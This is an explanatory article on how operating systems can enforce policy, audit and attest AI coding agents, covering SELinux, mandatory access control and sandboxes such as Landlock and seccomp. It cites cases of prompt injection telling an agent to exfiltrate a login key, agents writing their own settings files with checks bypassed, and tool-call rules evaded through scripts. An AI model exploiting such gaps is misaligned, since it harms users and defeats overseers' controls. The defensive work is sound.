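# Operating-system enforcement of policy, audit and attestation for AI agents

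## How an AI agent's actions reach the operating system

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal, together with the processes it starts. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI edit files and run commands on a developer's own machine. Assistants such as the open-source OpenClaw also handle their owner's mail and calendar. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the loop by sending the model its input, reading the tool calls in the output, carrying them out and returning the results. Anything the agent does to a file, a program or a network connection on that machine goes through the operating system. The operating system can therefore refuse an action (policy enforcement), record it (audit), and help prove to others what software was running (attestation).

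### One request, from text to system calls

Suppose a developer types "run the tests" to a coding agent in a JavaScript project. The model responds with a structured tool call that names a shell tool and gives it one argument, the command `npm test` (npm is the usual package manager for JavaScript). The harness parses the call and checks it against its permission rules. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the user then sees a prompt with the description "Run the test suite", the command, and options that include approving all later commands of the same form. Once the user approves, the harness starts a shell and passes it the command text.

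From this point, neither the model nor the harness controls what happens. The shell finds the npm program and calls the kernel to start it. The kernel is the privileged core of the operating system, through which programs reach files, devices and the network. npm opens the project's `package.json` file, looks up the entry called "test", and starts another shell to run whatever command it contains. In this example, the command runs a script that starts a test runner, opens hundreds of source files and connects to a local database.

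Each of these steps is a system call, a program's request to the kernel. On Linux, typical ones are `execve` to start a program, `openat` to open a file and `connect` to open a network connection. The program puts the call's number and arguments into processor registers and executes a special instruction. The processor then switches to a privileged mode and continues at an entry point that the kernel set in advance. The kernel checks the request, carries it out or rejects it, and returns a result or an error code. An ordinary program can reach the disk or the network card only through system calls or through memory that the kernel has already mapped for it.

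A check on a tool call can examine only the command text, such as `npm test`. That text doesn't determine what will run, because the command runs whatever script is listed in `package.json`, and the agent may have edited that entry a minute earlier. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for enforcing agents' policies inside the Linux kernel, gives the example of a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. When the agent runs the script, a tool-call rule against commits has nothing to match, and the paper's experiments confirm that such rules miss violations of this kind. Claude Code splits compound commands into their parts and strips common wrappers before comparing them with its rules, but Anthropic still warns that a rule on command text "isn't a security boundary around the program". The company also offers a sandbox for shell commands,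 which users must switch on. According to Anthropic, the operating system then applies the sandbox's limits to the command and every process it starts.

The kernel receives every system call, whichever program makes it. Zheng and colleagues note that a private Git client would get past a rule on the program name `git` but would still have to write files and open connections. However, the kernel can't tell what the calls are for. Nothing in a stream of `openat` calls identifies it as a test run, and when the kernel refuses a call, it returns only an error code, which doesn't tell the agent which rule it broke. *ClawLess* (2026), another design that checks agents' system calls, has to map even a simple abstract right such as "read" to several different calls, and some calls need different rights depending on their arguments.

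The kernel also cannot control what happens beyond the machine's network card. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a single agent action can affect tools, other agents and external services. A kernel can block the connection to a hosted database, but if it allows an encrypted connection, it cannot readily tell a query from a command to delete all the data.

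### Processes, accounts and privilege

A process is a running program with its own memory, its own list of open files and a user account whose permissions it has. The processor keeps each process's memory separate using address tables that only the kernel can change. A new process normally inherits the account of the process that started it. So if the developer starts the agent from a terminal, the harness, the shell, npm and the test script all run under the developer's account. When one of them opens a file, the kernel checks that account against the file's owner and permission settings. The test script can therefore open any file the developer can, including the source code but also private login keys, the browser profile and every other project on the machine.

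Privilege can refer to an account or to a processor mode. The administrator's account, called root on Linux, can override most permission checks. The processor runs the kernel in a privileged mode, called ring 0 on Intel and AMD chips, and ordinary programs in ring 3, even those run by root. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the hardware term as a metaphor for agents, although an agent's process runs in ring 3 like any other program. They object that whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether it follows instructions from the user, a web page or a downloaded extension, and that the agent has no lower privilege level within it for untrusted material. In tests on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, they found that all three allowed a process to read the environment variables of another process run by the same user, including secrets such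 as API keys.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The usual standard for judging a checking mechanism comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it, but no system on the market could safely keep those users apart. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user or program is allowed to do.

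The list takes the form of a matrix. Its rows are subjects, the users and programs that act. Its columns are objects, the things they act on. If M[s, o] is the set of rights that subject s holds over object o, the monitor allows s to perform operation r on o exactly when r is in M[s, o]. A matrix for the test run might look like this:

| Subject | Project source | Private login key | Test database | Public internet |
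|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own terminal | read, write | read | connect | connect |
| Harness | read, write | none | none | connect |
| Test script | read | none | connect | none |

Ordinary Linux file permissions cannot distinguish between these rows. All three subjects run under one account, so the permissions give them the same access to files.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that could alter it could bypass its checks. It must always be invoked, because if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements themselves. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. Anderson thought little of the alternative, which was to hire a "tiger team" to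 break in and repair whatever it found. If a team failed to break in, the system's security would still be unknown, and no known team had yet failed.

The report applied these requirements to the Honeywell 635 and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory. For input and output, however, the program had to call the GCOS supervisor, most of which ran with that check switched off. Even if the supervisor counted as part of the mechanism, it was too large to analyse, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, and testers had already penetrated it several times. Today's general-purpose kernels are much larger. Li and colleagues point to seL4, a small kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, as evidence that a real system can meet the requirement.

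A policy also depends on parts beyond the monitor. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software, including the monitor, whose failure could break the policy. "Trusted" means that people rely on these parts, whether or not the parts are trustworthy. For a kernel rule that stops the test script from accessing the login key, the base contains the processor, the firmware that started the machine, the kernel, the program that loaded the rule, and the rule itself. It excludes npm and the tests, because nothing they do can break the rule.

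Which components count as trusted depends partly on what a system's designers assume. Zheng and colleagues count only their enforcement engine in the kernel and the rules that a privileged process loads before the agent starts. But they also treat kernel compromise as out of scope, so in practice their users must also trust the rest of Linux.

### Who may change the rules

Under discretionary control, the owner of an object decides who may use it. Ordinary file permissions work this way. Only the developer's account can read the developer's login key, and the developer can change that with one command. Any program running under the same account can change it too, including an agent and anything the agent starts. The scheme protects people sharing a machine from one another but does little to protect a person from their own programs.

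Under mandatory control, an administrator sets the rules, and ordinary users and programs cannot change them, even for files they own. Anderson's basic requirement already includes this idea, since it limits a program to the references authorised "by an external authority" for the user it serves. In the matrix above, an administrator could deny the test script access to the login key, and neither the script nor the agent could restore it.

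Rules for agents are hard to write because somebody must write them before knowing what the agent will do. Zhou and Zhang observe that a user usually states a goal and the agent chooses the operations as it works, and that two ways of reaching the same goal may need quite different permissions. A mandatory rule strict enough to prevent a theft may also prevent the agent from running tests.

### Why the agent counts as untrusted

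The Air Force study considered a "malicious user", a person with a legitimate account who sets out to defeat the controls. Anderson (1972) explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that the term spared the designers a pointless argument about motives, because a foreign spy and a disgruntled employee call for the same defence.

That reasoning also applies to AI agents. Suppose that during the test run the agent reads the developer's login key and sends it to an outside server. The model may have mistaken the key for test data and the server for the project's own. It may have followed a comment in a source file that told it to send the key. This is called prompt injection, where the model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. Or training may have left the model with a misaligned goal, one that its makers did not intend and that the key would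 help it achieve. In all of these cases the kernel receives the same `openat` and `connect` calls, from the same process, under the same account.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, treat the language model as completely untrusted. They compare it to a computer user who falls for a phishing email, and do not expect models to become immune to such manipulation in the foreseeable future. Protection therefore has to work even when an attacker controls the model's output.

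Distrusting the agent limits how far damage spreads, but somebody still has to review its work. Anderson's malicious user had no legitimate need for the secret files, whereas an agent needs much of the access that could do harm. To repair a bug, it must be able to change the source code, and a kernel that allows this also allows bad changes. Zheng and colleagues relax the assumption of distrust for part of their system. Rules loaded before the agent starts are meant to hold against a hostile agent, while rules the agent writes for itself during a task only help one that is cooperative but makes mistakes.

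### The agent compared with an operating system

Pirch and colleagues compare the agent with an operating system. They studied OpenClaw and similar assistants, which run on the user's machine and accept third-party "skills", packages of instructions that sometimes include code. Their term "agent runtime" refers roughly to the harness.

| Part of the agent | Operating-system counterpart | Common role |
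|---|---|---|
| Language model | User | Untrusted actor |
| Agent runtime | Kernel | Mediator between the actor and the resources |
| Tools | System calls | Interface for requesting an action |
| Skills | Programs | Unit of added functionality |
| Model's context (its current input text) | Memory | Temporary storage |
| Files | Storage | Permanent storage |
| Gateway for incoming messages | Network | Communication |
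| Timed jobs | Scheduler | Planning of execution |

The comparison usefully describes what a safe agent would need, but its most important row does not hold. The processor protects a real kernel from the programs that the kernel checks. In many of these agents, as Pirch and colleagues say, the model, the agent's core, the tools, the memory and the file access all operate in a single trust domain, often with no separately privileged monitor. A tool that runs under the same account as the runtime, with no boundary between them, may be able to rewrite the runtime's settings or replace one of its helper programs. Such a "kernel" does not meet Anderson's requirement that it be tamper-proof, and attacks on four agents in the same study succeeded against protections of this sort.

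Other rows are also only approximate matches. A kernel offers a fixed set of calls, while an agent can acquire new tools as it runs, and its shell tool accepts any command. A skill usually describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses different tool calls on different occasions to carry it out. The tools share one context, so one tool's output can influence how the next is used, whereas an operating system gives each process its own memory.

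Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents because they considered their environments more tightly controlled. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found a milder form of the same weakness. Each agent could write to its own settings file when permission checks were bypassed, and Gemini CLI could also do so in its automatic-editing mode. They did not test whether the agents then adopted the changed settings. Li and colleagues also looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found a counterpart with essentially the same behaviour for 11 and none for 65, most of which are protections. Their experiments covered only 25 mechanisms, so many of these findings rest on documentation and argument. Still, both studies suggest that a monitor for an agent belongs outside the agent. The kernel is an obvious place for it, since the processor already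 prevents ordinary programs from altering the kernel.

### Policy, audit and attestation

A package used by the test script might try to read the login key and send it away. Before an action takes effect, the kernel checks it against a policy, which is a set of rules about which actions may proceed. Of policy enforcement, audit and attestation, only enforcement can keep the key from being sent. But the kernel can refuse only what a rule covers, and a rule strict enough to stop every conceivable theft would leave the agent unable to work.

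Audit records what happened. It cannot bring the key back, but an investigator can use the record to find out which process opened the file, which server received the connection and what else the script touched, including actions that no rule foresaw. The record therefore has to come from somewhere the agent cannot reach. Most agents keep their own transcript, but Li and colleagues note that the agent's tools can modify the files that hold it, whereas in an ordinary operating system the kernel writes the audit trail.

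Attestation provides evidence about a machine to people who do not control it. Before a company's server gives an agent a database password, the company may want evidence that the agent's machine started the expected kernel and loaded the expected policy. The machine takes a cryptographic hash of each piece of software before using it, and a protected component signs the hashes so that the server can check them. A copy of the policy or the log would not be enough, because an altered kernel could supply both without enforcing any rules. The signed hashes show which software the machine loaded, but not what the agent did afterwards or whether the policy was good.

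## Mandatory access control as a precedent

For about fifty years, administrators have used mandatory access control to run programs they did not trust, first on military computers and later on Linux servers and phones. Users of AI agents have much the same need. In most versions, the operating system attaches a label to every process and object, and the kernel compares the two labels when a process tries to access an object. The versions differ mainly in what the labels contain and how the kernel compares them.

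### Levels of secrecy and integrity

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out the beginnings of the mathematical model that now carries their names. They worked at MITRE, a research organisation that serves the US government, and the model suits military secrecy levels such as Confidential and Secret. If L(s) is the level of a process s and L(o) is the level of a file o, there are two main rules:

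- s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

The read rule matches the way armed forces handle paper, but the write rule exists because an officer with a Secret clearance may be reliable while the officer's programs are not. One of those programs could copy a Secret report into a file that anyone can read. If a process s reads file a and then writes to file b, the rules require L(a) ≤ L(s) ≤ L(b), so the data never moves to a lower level. The same holds for any chain of processes and files, as long as no level changes along the way.

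McLean (1987) attacked that last condition with an imaginary "System Z", which responds to any request by downgrading everything to the lowest level and then granting the request. Every state of System Z meets the model's definition of security, though the system protects nothing. Some defenders replied that the model implicitly forbids changes of level. McLean pointed out that the model's own application to Multics, an early time-sharing system, includes a rule that changes levels, and argued that a model without such changes would be too restrictive. The protection therefore depends as much on who may change levels as on the two inequalities.

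Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, later reversed the rules to protect integrity, meaning the trustworthiness of data and programs. A trusted process may not read untrusted data, which might corrupt it, and an untrusted process may not write to trusted files. The low-water-mark variant permits the read but lowers the process to the level of what it has read. With I for the integrity level, the models compare as follows:

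| Model | s may read o if | s may write to o if | Effect of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula | L(s) ≥ L(o) | L(o) ≥ L(s) | none |
| Biba | I(o) ≥ I(s) | I(s) ≥ I(o) | none |
| Low-water-mark | always | I(s) ≥ I(o) | I(s) becomes the lower of I(s) and I(o) |

Timothy Fraser built the low-water-mark rule into a Linux module. His paper *LOMAC* describes just two levels. System programs, libraries and configuration files are high, while users' processes, users' files and programs that read from the network are low. A file's level never changes, but a process can drop from high to low. A low process cannot alter the high part of the system even if it runs as root. In a mailing-list message titled *LWM*, Fraser (2000) wrote that he put compatibility ahead of quality of protection, and conceded that other models confine programs more precisely.

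A coding agent starts reading web pages and other people's source code within minutes, so LOMAC would soon drop it to the low level. The agent could then no longer damage system programs. But the developer's source code and private login key are also at the low level, so LOMAC does not protect them from the agent. If an administrator raised the project's files to the high level, the agent could not edit them after reading its first web page. Systems that track labels through many steps of a task have the same problem.

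### Type enforcement

Security levels cannot express many ordinary access rules. For example, a test runner and a mail program may be equally trustworthy, yet neither needs the other's files. Type enforcement, which Earl Boebert and Richard Kain proposed in 1985, does not use levels. An administrator assigns each process to a domain and each object to a type, then lists the operations that each domain may perform on each type, and the system refuses all others.

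Suppose the test script from the `npm test` example runs in a domain called `test_t`. The project's source files have the type `source_t`, the test reports `output_t`, and the private login key `key_t`. A simplified policy needs two rules:

`allow test_t source_t:file read;`

`allow test_t output_t:file { create read write unlink };`

These rules give the following decisions ("unlink" is the permission to delete):

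| Attempt by a process in `test_t` | Source file | Test report | Login key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | allowed | allowed | denied |
| Write | denied | allowed | denied |
| Delete | denied | allowed | denied |

Ordinary file permissions would allow all nine attempts, because the developer's account owns all three files.

Type enforcement can also force data through a checkpoint. *The Inevitability of Failure* (Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues, 1998) calls this an assured pipeline. For example, an agent's domain might write only to a "draft" type, a review program's domain might read drafts and write releases, and no other domain might write releases. Security levels cannot enforce this on their own because their ordering is transitive. If they let data flow from draft to review and from review to release, they also let it flow directly from draft to release.

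A process needs some way to enter its domain. Loscocco and Smalley, in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* (2001), describe how this works in Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed. Their example uses six rules to cover `insmod`, a small program that loads extra code into the kernel. The first two let the administrator's domain run the program file and start a process in the `insmod` domain. The third allows only that program file to serve as the domain's entry point. The other three let the new process use files its parent had open, load code into the kernel, and notify its parent when it exits.

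The same example policy confined the Netscape web browser, which, like an AI agent, works for a user while handling material that strangers wrote. When a user started Netscape, SELinux moved it into a domain with only some of the user's permissions. Users could mark some files that the browser could not read and others that it could write to.

### From security hook to cached answer

SELinux grew out of a research system called Flask. *The Flask Security Architecture* (Spencer, Smalley and colleagues, 1999) describes how Flask separated the code that makes access decisions, called the security server, from the code that enforces them, such as the file system. An administrator could then change the policy without altering the file system. When the NSA presented SELinux to Linux developers, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, favoured a general interface that competing security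 projects could share. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting interface, a set of security hooks throughout the kernel.

In current terms, an attempt by the test script to read the login key goes through these steps:

1. The script calls `openat` with the key's path, and the kernel follows the path to its internal record of the file, the inode.
2. The kernel applies the ordinary file permissions. If they forbade the access, the call would fail here and SELinux would play no part. They allow it, because the developer owns the key.
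3. Just before the access, the kernel reaches a security hook and calls the function that SELinux has registered there.
4. SELinux takes the label of the process, the label of the file, the kind of object and the permission requested. Internally each label is an integer that stands for a longer text, which includes a user, a role and a type.
5. SELinux looks up this combination in a cache. Each entry holds the decisions on all permissions for one pair of labels and one kind of object.
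6. If there is no entry, the security server works out the decisions from the policy, and the cache stores them.
7. No rule allows `test_t` to read `key_t`, so the hook returns an error and `openat` fails.

The cache keeps these checks fast. When Spencer and colleagues compiled a small program five times on Flask, the enforcing code needed 681,335 decisions, and only 39 reached the security server. In their tests, a short exchange of messages between two processes took 13.5 microseconds without Flask's checks, 14.4 with a cached decision, and 82.5 when the security server had to compute one.

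In Loscocco and Smalley's tests, SELinux made one-byte reads and writes take 33% longer but added only one second to a Linux kernel compilation that took 11 minutes 14 seconds without it. They also found no slowdown on a web server, but the server was already sending 8.3 megabits a second over a 10-megabit connection, so the network may have hidden any slowdown. Using a much faster network card, Wright and colleagues measured about 16% fewer connections per second with SELinux on a single-processor kernel and about 21% fewer on a multiprocessor one. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model's output, so this overhead matters less for an agent than for a busy web server.

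Each hook runs after the kernel has found the actual object a program is trying to access. Checking each system call as it enters the kernel would have been simpler, but Wright and colleagues rejected this because the check would have only what the program supplied, such as a file name. That name might come to refer to a different file between the check and the access. Spencer and colleagues add that some decisions never appear at the system-call interface. Flask, for instance, checked permission to use a piece of memory when a program first accessed it.

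Most of the hooks can only deny access. If the ordinary permissions already deny it, the kernel does not call the module, apart from some checks on administrator privileges. A faulty SELinux policy can therefore stop a program from working, but it will seldom give the program access it would not otherwise have.

Flask's designers also wanted to withdraw permissions that a program was already using. On an ordinary Unix system, a program that has opened a file for writing can keep writing to it after the file's owner changes the permissions. SELinux repeats the permission check on each read and write, so a policy change takes effect on files that are already open. An operator needs this to stop an agent halfway through a task. In the 2001 version, though, a policy change did not cut off a program's access to file contents it had already mapped into its memory.

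A more basic limit of the design is that each decision depends only on two labels, a kind of object and a permission. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a request to change a process's priority, where a sensible policy would consider the number requested. Flask could treat raising and lowering the priority as separate permissions, but could not practically have one for every value. Similarly, type enforcement can allow or forbid an agent's process to read a file containing a database password, but it cannot make that access depend on whether the user has approved a particular query.

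### Path rules and Windows integrity levels

AppArmor, which Ubuntu and Debian use by default, runs on the same Linux hooks but controls access by file path. An administrator writes a profile for a program, listing the paths it may use. For the test script, the line `/home/dev/project/** r,` would allow reading anywhere in the project, and `/home/dev/project/out/** rw,` would also allow writing in the output folder. A profile is easier to read than a list of types, and it covers new files as soon as the script creates them in a listed folder.

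The drawback of path rules is that one file can have several names, so the rules must control the creation of new names as well as the opening of existing ones. SELinux attaches the label to the inode, so the label stays with the file whatever its name. But the labels have to be maintained. Loscocco and Smalley describe a tool that sets every file's label from a list of path patterns. If an administrator relabels a file by hand and forgets to update the list, the next run of the tool undoes the change.

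Windows has used four integrity levels (low, medium, high and system) since Vista. A process normally starts at medium, or at high if the user grants it administrator rights, and its children inherit its level unless it starts them lower. A process may change or delete an object only if its own level is at least as high as the object's. This is Biba's write rule without the read rule, so a trusted program may still open an untrusted file. Internet Explorer 7 ran its web-facing processes at low.

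An agent running at low integrity on Windows could not change the developer's ordinary files, which have medium integrity. It could usually still read them, including the login key, because integrity levels do little to protect secrets. It could fix a bug in the project only if somebody lowered the integrity level of the source files, which would let every other low-integrity process change them too.

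### The Orange Book and the market

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating the security of commercial computer systems. Class C2 required individual logins, auditing and discretionary access control. The National Academies summarise class B1 as adding labels and mandatory access control. Classes B2, B3 and A1 required increasingly rigorous design.

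Lipner (2015) recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the Orange Book's developers expected vendors to pass C2, move on to B1, which officials called "mandatory access control training wheels", and then build the systems at B2 and above that the government really wanted. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or higher. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it, and the government settled for a campaign with the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner's figures show 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, 15 of them at B2 or above, and some products were evaluated several times.

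Mandatory access control suffered from poor usability as well as weak demand. The Naval Research Laboratory tested a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model for military email, with messages at several levels of secrecy. According to Lipner, it was almost unusable and hard to use securely. This was probably because the model's write rule stops a process that has opened a Secret message from sending an unclassified reply. Designers made such systems workable by exempting certain "trusted processes" from the rules, but each exemption weakened the guarantee the rules were supposed to give.

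Lipner notes that products with an official rating fared no better than the rest when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s. He judges that the Orange Book failed to create a supply of high-security systems, though it probably encouraged vendors to include logins, auditing and discretionary access control.

### Why application checks need support from below

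Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues argued in 1998 that applications cannot be made secure on an operating system without mandatory access control. They worked at the NSA and were developing such controls. They divided an application's access check into an enforcer, which intercepts a request, and a decider, which consults the rules. A hostile program can defeat the check if it can alter either part or the rules, impersonate the decider, or reach the data without going through the enforcer. Discretionary permissions do not prevent these attacks, because programs the user runs can change them.

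An agent's harness fits this description closely, since its permission prompt enforces the rules in its settings file. Li and colleagues found that coding agents could write to their own settings files with permission checks bypassed, which is an instance of the weakness that the 1998 paper describes. The paper also recommends a "trusted path", a way for users to be sure that they are dealing with the real security software. Users can't be sure that an approval prompt in a terminal is real if other programs can write to the same terminal.

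The argument establishes that the check needs protection from outside the application, but not that this protection must use labels. A separate user account or a virtual machine can also keep an agent away from the harness's settings, if the harness runs outside that account or machine. Mandatory control is also not sufficient by itself. Loscocco and colleagues call assurance, the evidence that a mechanism works as intended, "the ultimate missing link".

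They also argued that mandatory control can help on personal computers, where the user is the administrator, by separating the user's everyday role from the role that may change the policy. SELinux's example policy required a password to enter the administrator's role. The password would stop an agent only if the developer had not already given it a way to run commands as administrator.

### Policy size and Android

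Type enforcement moves the difficulty from the mechanism to the policy. The 2001 version of SELinux had 17 permissions for files alone. With 100 domains and 200 types, an administrator would face 100 × 200 × 17 = 340,000 possible file permissions. Most can stay denied, but someone has to find out which permissions the programs need. Policies for general-purpose Linux distributions run to tens of thousands of rules.

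Loscocco and Smalley acknowledged that writing such a policy and checking that it met its purpose could be "a challenging task", and thought ordinary users would need ready-made policies. A rule that is too loose causes no visible problem until an attack, while one that is too strict breaks a working program, often with the same "permission denied" message as an ordinary file permission. Administrators are therefore tempted to loosen the policy or turn it off. Some systems have a learning mode that records what a program does and drafts rules from it, but the draft will allow any unwanted behaviour that occurred during the recording.

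Fraser designed LOMAC to avoid this burden by requiring almost no configuration. The evidence that he succeeded is slight. *LOMAC* reports no formal usability study, only that the chief scientist at Fraser's laboratory used the module on his own workstation.

Mandatory access control has had its large success on Android. In 2014, Lipner saw little use of Red Hat's version of SELinux outside some national-security work, but that same year Android 5.0 enforced SELinux by default on ordinary phones. Several conditions made this possible. Google and the phone makers write the policy, so phone owners never see it. Each release has a known set of system services, and engineers can find out what each service needs by testing. Android already gave each app its own Linux account, and apps request access to things such as contacts and the camera through a fixed set of interfaces. The policy can therefore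 group millions of apps into a few broad domains, rather than have separate rules for each, and confine the system services more tightly.

### What agents share with earlier programs, and what they lack

Like Netscape, an agent is exposed to material from strangers. The programs it starts stay in its domain unless a rule moves them to another, so one policy can cover them all, from `npm` to the test script. A company's administrator can install the policy on every developer's machine, as phone makers do on Android phones.

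`insmod` does the same job every time, so six rules can describe what it needs, but an agent's needs change from task to task. The same coding agent may repair a bug in the morning and publish a release in the afternoon. A single fixed domain has to contain the permissions for all of its tasks, so during any one task the agent also holds every permission that only the other tasks need. A separate domain for each task would remove the excess, but somebody would have to write a policy before each task begins, and how to write agent policies has become a research problem. A harness can instead start each tool with restrictions that the process places on itself, but then the harness rather than an administrator sets the limits.

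SELinux also chooses a domain largely by the program file that a process runs. This works when the file determines what the process does, but agents do much of their work through shells and language interpreters, whose behavior depends on the script they run. An administrator can tie a domain to one particular script, but this gives little protection if the agent can rewrite the script.

Secrecy levels fit agents even worse. Most harnesses send what the agent reads to a model on another company's servers. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, a harness that had read a confidential file could no longer write to a connection at a lower level, so it could not send anything to its model. The administrator could declare the connection confidential, which means trusting the model's provider with the data. The administrator could also exempt the harness as a trusted process, but the harness is the program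 that handles everything the agent reads.

Type enforcement still suits the parts of an agent's work that do not change. Hardly any coding task requires access to the browser profile or permission to alter the audit log, so an administrator can forbid both once for all tasks. Some of the agent's tools also need only permissions that are easy to list. The program that logs in to a code server must read the private key, but the agent does not need to. A policy can give the login program its own domain, as SELinux did for `insmod`, and let the agent start that program but not read the key. The agent could still use the login program to upload bad code to any server that the policy allows.

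## Sandboxes for agent processes

A sandbox limits which resources a process and its children can reach. A harness can build one for a single command, using only the developer's own account, and discard it when the command ends, whereas an administrator installs an SELinux policy for a whole machine. Linux and macOS let ordinary accounts build sandboxes because a sandbox only takes access away.

### Why a sandbox also confines child processes

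To run `npm test` in a sandbox, the harness starts a child process, which restricts itself and then replaces its own program with the shell. The kernel stores the restrictions in its record of the process, copies them to every process that the shell starts, and keeps them when one of those processes loads a different program. No system call removes them. The sandbox therefore confines npm and the test runner, even though their developers never planned for it. The harness keeps its full access.

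Some programs, such as `sudo`, run with administrator rights no matter who starts them. If a sandboxed process started one, the program would run with high privileges under restrictions its developers did not expect. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel documentation for the Linux sandboxing feature of that name, calls such programs potential "confused deputies" because an attacker might misuse their privileges. An ordinary process must therefore set the `no_new_privs` flag before it restricts itself with Landlock. After that, neither the process nor its children can gain privileges by starting a program.

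A sandbox does not restrict programs outside it, and a confined process may be able to get one of those programs to act on its behalf. Anthropic gives the example of Docker, a service that runs containers. A command that can reach Docker's socket, a local communication channel, effectively has access to the whole machine, because the Docker service runs outside the sandbox and carries out the command's requests.

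### Capabilities and Capsicum

A file path is only text, so any program can produce the path of the developer's private login key, and the kernel has to decide each time whether the program's account may use that file. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object that also carries rights over it. Holding the capability is enough to use the object, and a program cannot even request access without it.

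Unix systems already have something similar. When a program opens a file for reading, the kernel records the file and the permitted operations in a table in its own memory, and gives the program a number, called a file descriptor, that refers to the entry. The program can use the descriptor or pass it to another process, but it cannot change the permission from reading to writing.

Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, builds a sandbox from these descriptors. Once a process enters "capability mode", it can no longer open anything by a global name such as an absolute path. It can use only the descriptors that it already holds or that another process gives it. Suppose a launcher starts the test script with only a read-only descriptor for the project folder. The script can open the source files under that folder, but it has no way to refer to the login key, so nobody needs to put the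 key on a list of forbidden files.

Capsicum's capability mode is difficult to use with ordinary programs because they open files by path. npm, for example, looks for its settings and libraries in fixed places, so somebody would have to adapt it before it could run in this mode. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox for agents and calls Capsicum the design's closest ancestor, but the sandbox uses Linux features that work with unmodified programs.

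Linux uses the word "capabilities" differently, for the separate privileges that make up the administrator's power. One, for example, allows a process to change network settings.

### Seccomp and the problem with file names

With seccomp, a process gives the kernel a small filter program, and the kernel runs it at the start of every system call that the process or its children make. The filter receives the call's number and argument values. It can let the call proceed, make it fail with an error, or end the process. Seccomp is a good way to block calls that an agent's commands never need, such as those that mount disks or load code into the kernel.

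A filter cannot block the test script's access to one particular file. An `openat` call passes the memory address where the file name is stored, and the filter cannot read that memory. Even if it could, the check would be unsafe because the threads of a process share memory, so one thread could change the name after the filter approved it and before the kernel used it. Linux's security hooks run later and avoid this race.

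A filter can also hand a call to a supervisor, a separate process that decides how to handle it. Wang and Zheng explain that the race remains if the supervisor approves an argument and lets the original call continue, because the kernel then rereads the argument from the program's memory. Their supervisor instead copies a network address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself.

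### Landlock

Landlock has been part of Linux since version 5.13. It uses the same security hooks as SELinux, but any process can apply it to itself. According to Salaün, this takes four steps:

1. The process creates a ruleset and lists the kinds of access that the ruleset will control. Everything on the list is forbidden unless a rule allows it, and everything else stays as it was.
2. It adds rules. A file rule names a folder and the rights that apply to everything beneath it. A network rule names a port, the number that identifies a service on a machine.
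3. It sets `no_new_privs`.
4. It applies the ruleset to itself.

A process already in a Landlock sandbox can add another ruleset as a new layer. Rᵢ(x) is the set of rights that layer i grants on a file or folder x. The layer's rights over a file p, written Gᵢ(p), are the union of Rᵢ(x) for p and all the folders above it. If n layers control the same kinds of access, the process has the rights G₁(p) ∩ … ∩ Gₙ(p) over p, so a new layer can remove rights but not add them.

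For example, the harness might grant reading and writing in the project and reading in the system folders. The test runner might then add a careless layer of its own, which grants reading everywhere and writing only in the folder for test reports:

| File | Harness's layer | Test runner's layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project source | read, write | read | read |
| Test report | read, write | read, write | read, write |
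| System library | read | read | read |
| Login key | none | read | none |

The kernel allows at most 16 layers. A harness, a shell and a package manager that each sandbox their child processes could reach that limit, so Salaün recommends building a ruleset only once per process.

Landlock's coverage has grown with each version of its interface. Salaün's October 2026 documentation goes up to version 12:

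| Version | What a ruleset can newly control |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reading, writing, creating, deleting and running files |
| 2 | Moving and linking files between folders, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | Cutting files short |
| 4 | TCP ports |
| 5 | Commands to devices |
| 6 | Signals and some local sockets that lead outside the sandbox |
| 9 | Local sockets that have a file path, such as Docker's |
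| 10 | UDP ports |
| 12 | Linux capabilities and namespaces |

Landlock versions 7, 8 and 11 changed logging and the way a process applies its rules. Landlock still cannot restrict several file operations, including reading a file's metadata and changing its permissions. In a test, a confined script could not read a login key, but it could find out the key's size or make the file readable by other accounts. Landlock's file rules also do not apply to files a process opened before entering the sandbox.

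Salaün advises programs to drop any restriction that the running kernel does not support and apply the rest. This protects users of old kernels as far as possible, but the same agent may run in a weaker sandbox on an older machine. Sandlock instead will not start on anything below version 6.

### Namespaces and Seatbelt

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource that all processes on the machine normally share. In a new mount namespace, a launcher can assemble a file tree that contains only the project folder, which is writable, and the system folders, which are read-only. Files left out of the tree, such as a login key, are still on the disk, but the processes have no path to them. A new network namespace starts with no connection to the outside. Bubblewrap, an open-source launcher, sets up these namespaces and runs a command in them. It can also make a subfolder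 such as `.git` read-only inside a writable project, which Landlock cannot do in a single layer because its rules only grant access.

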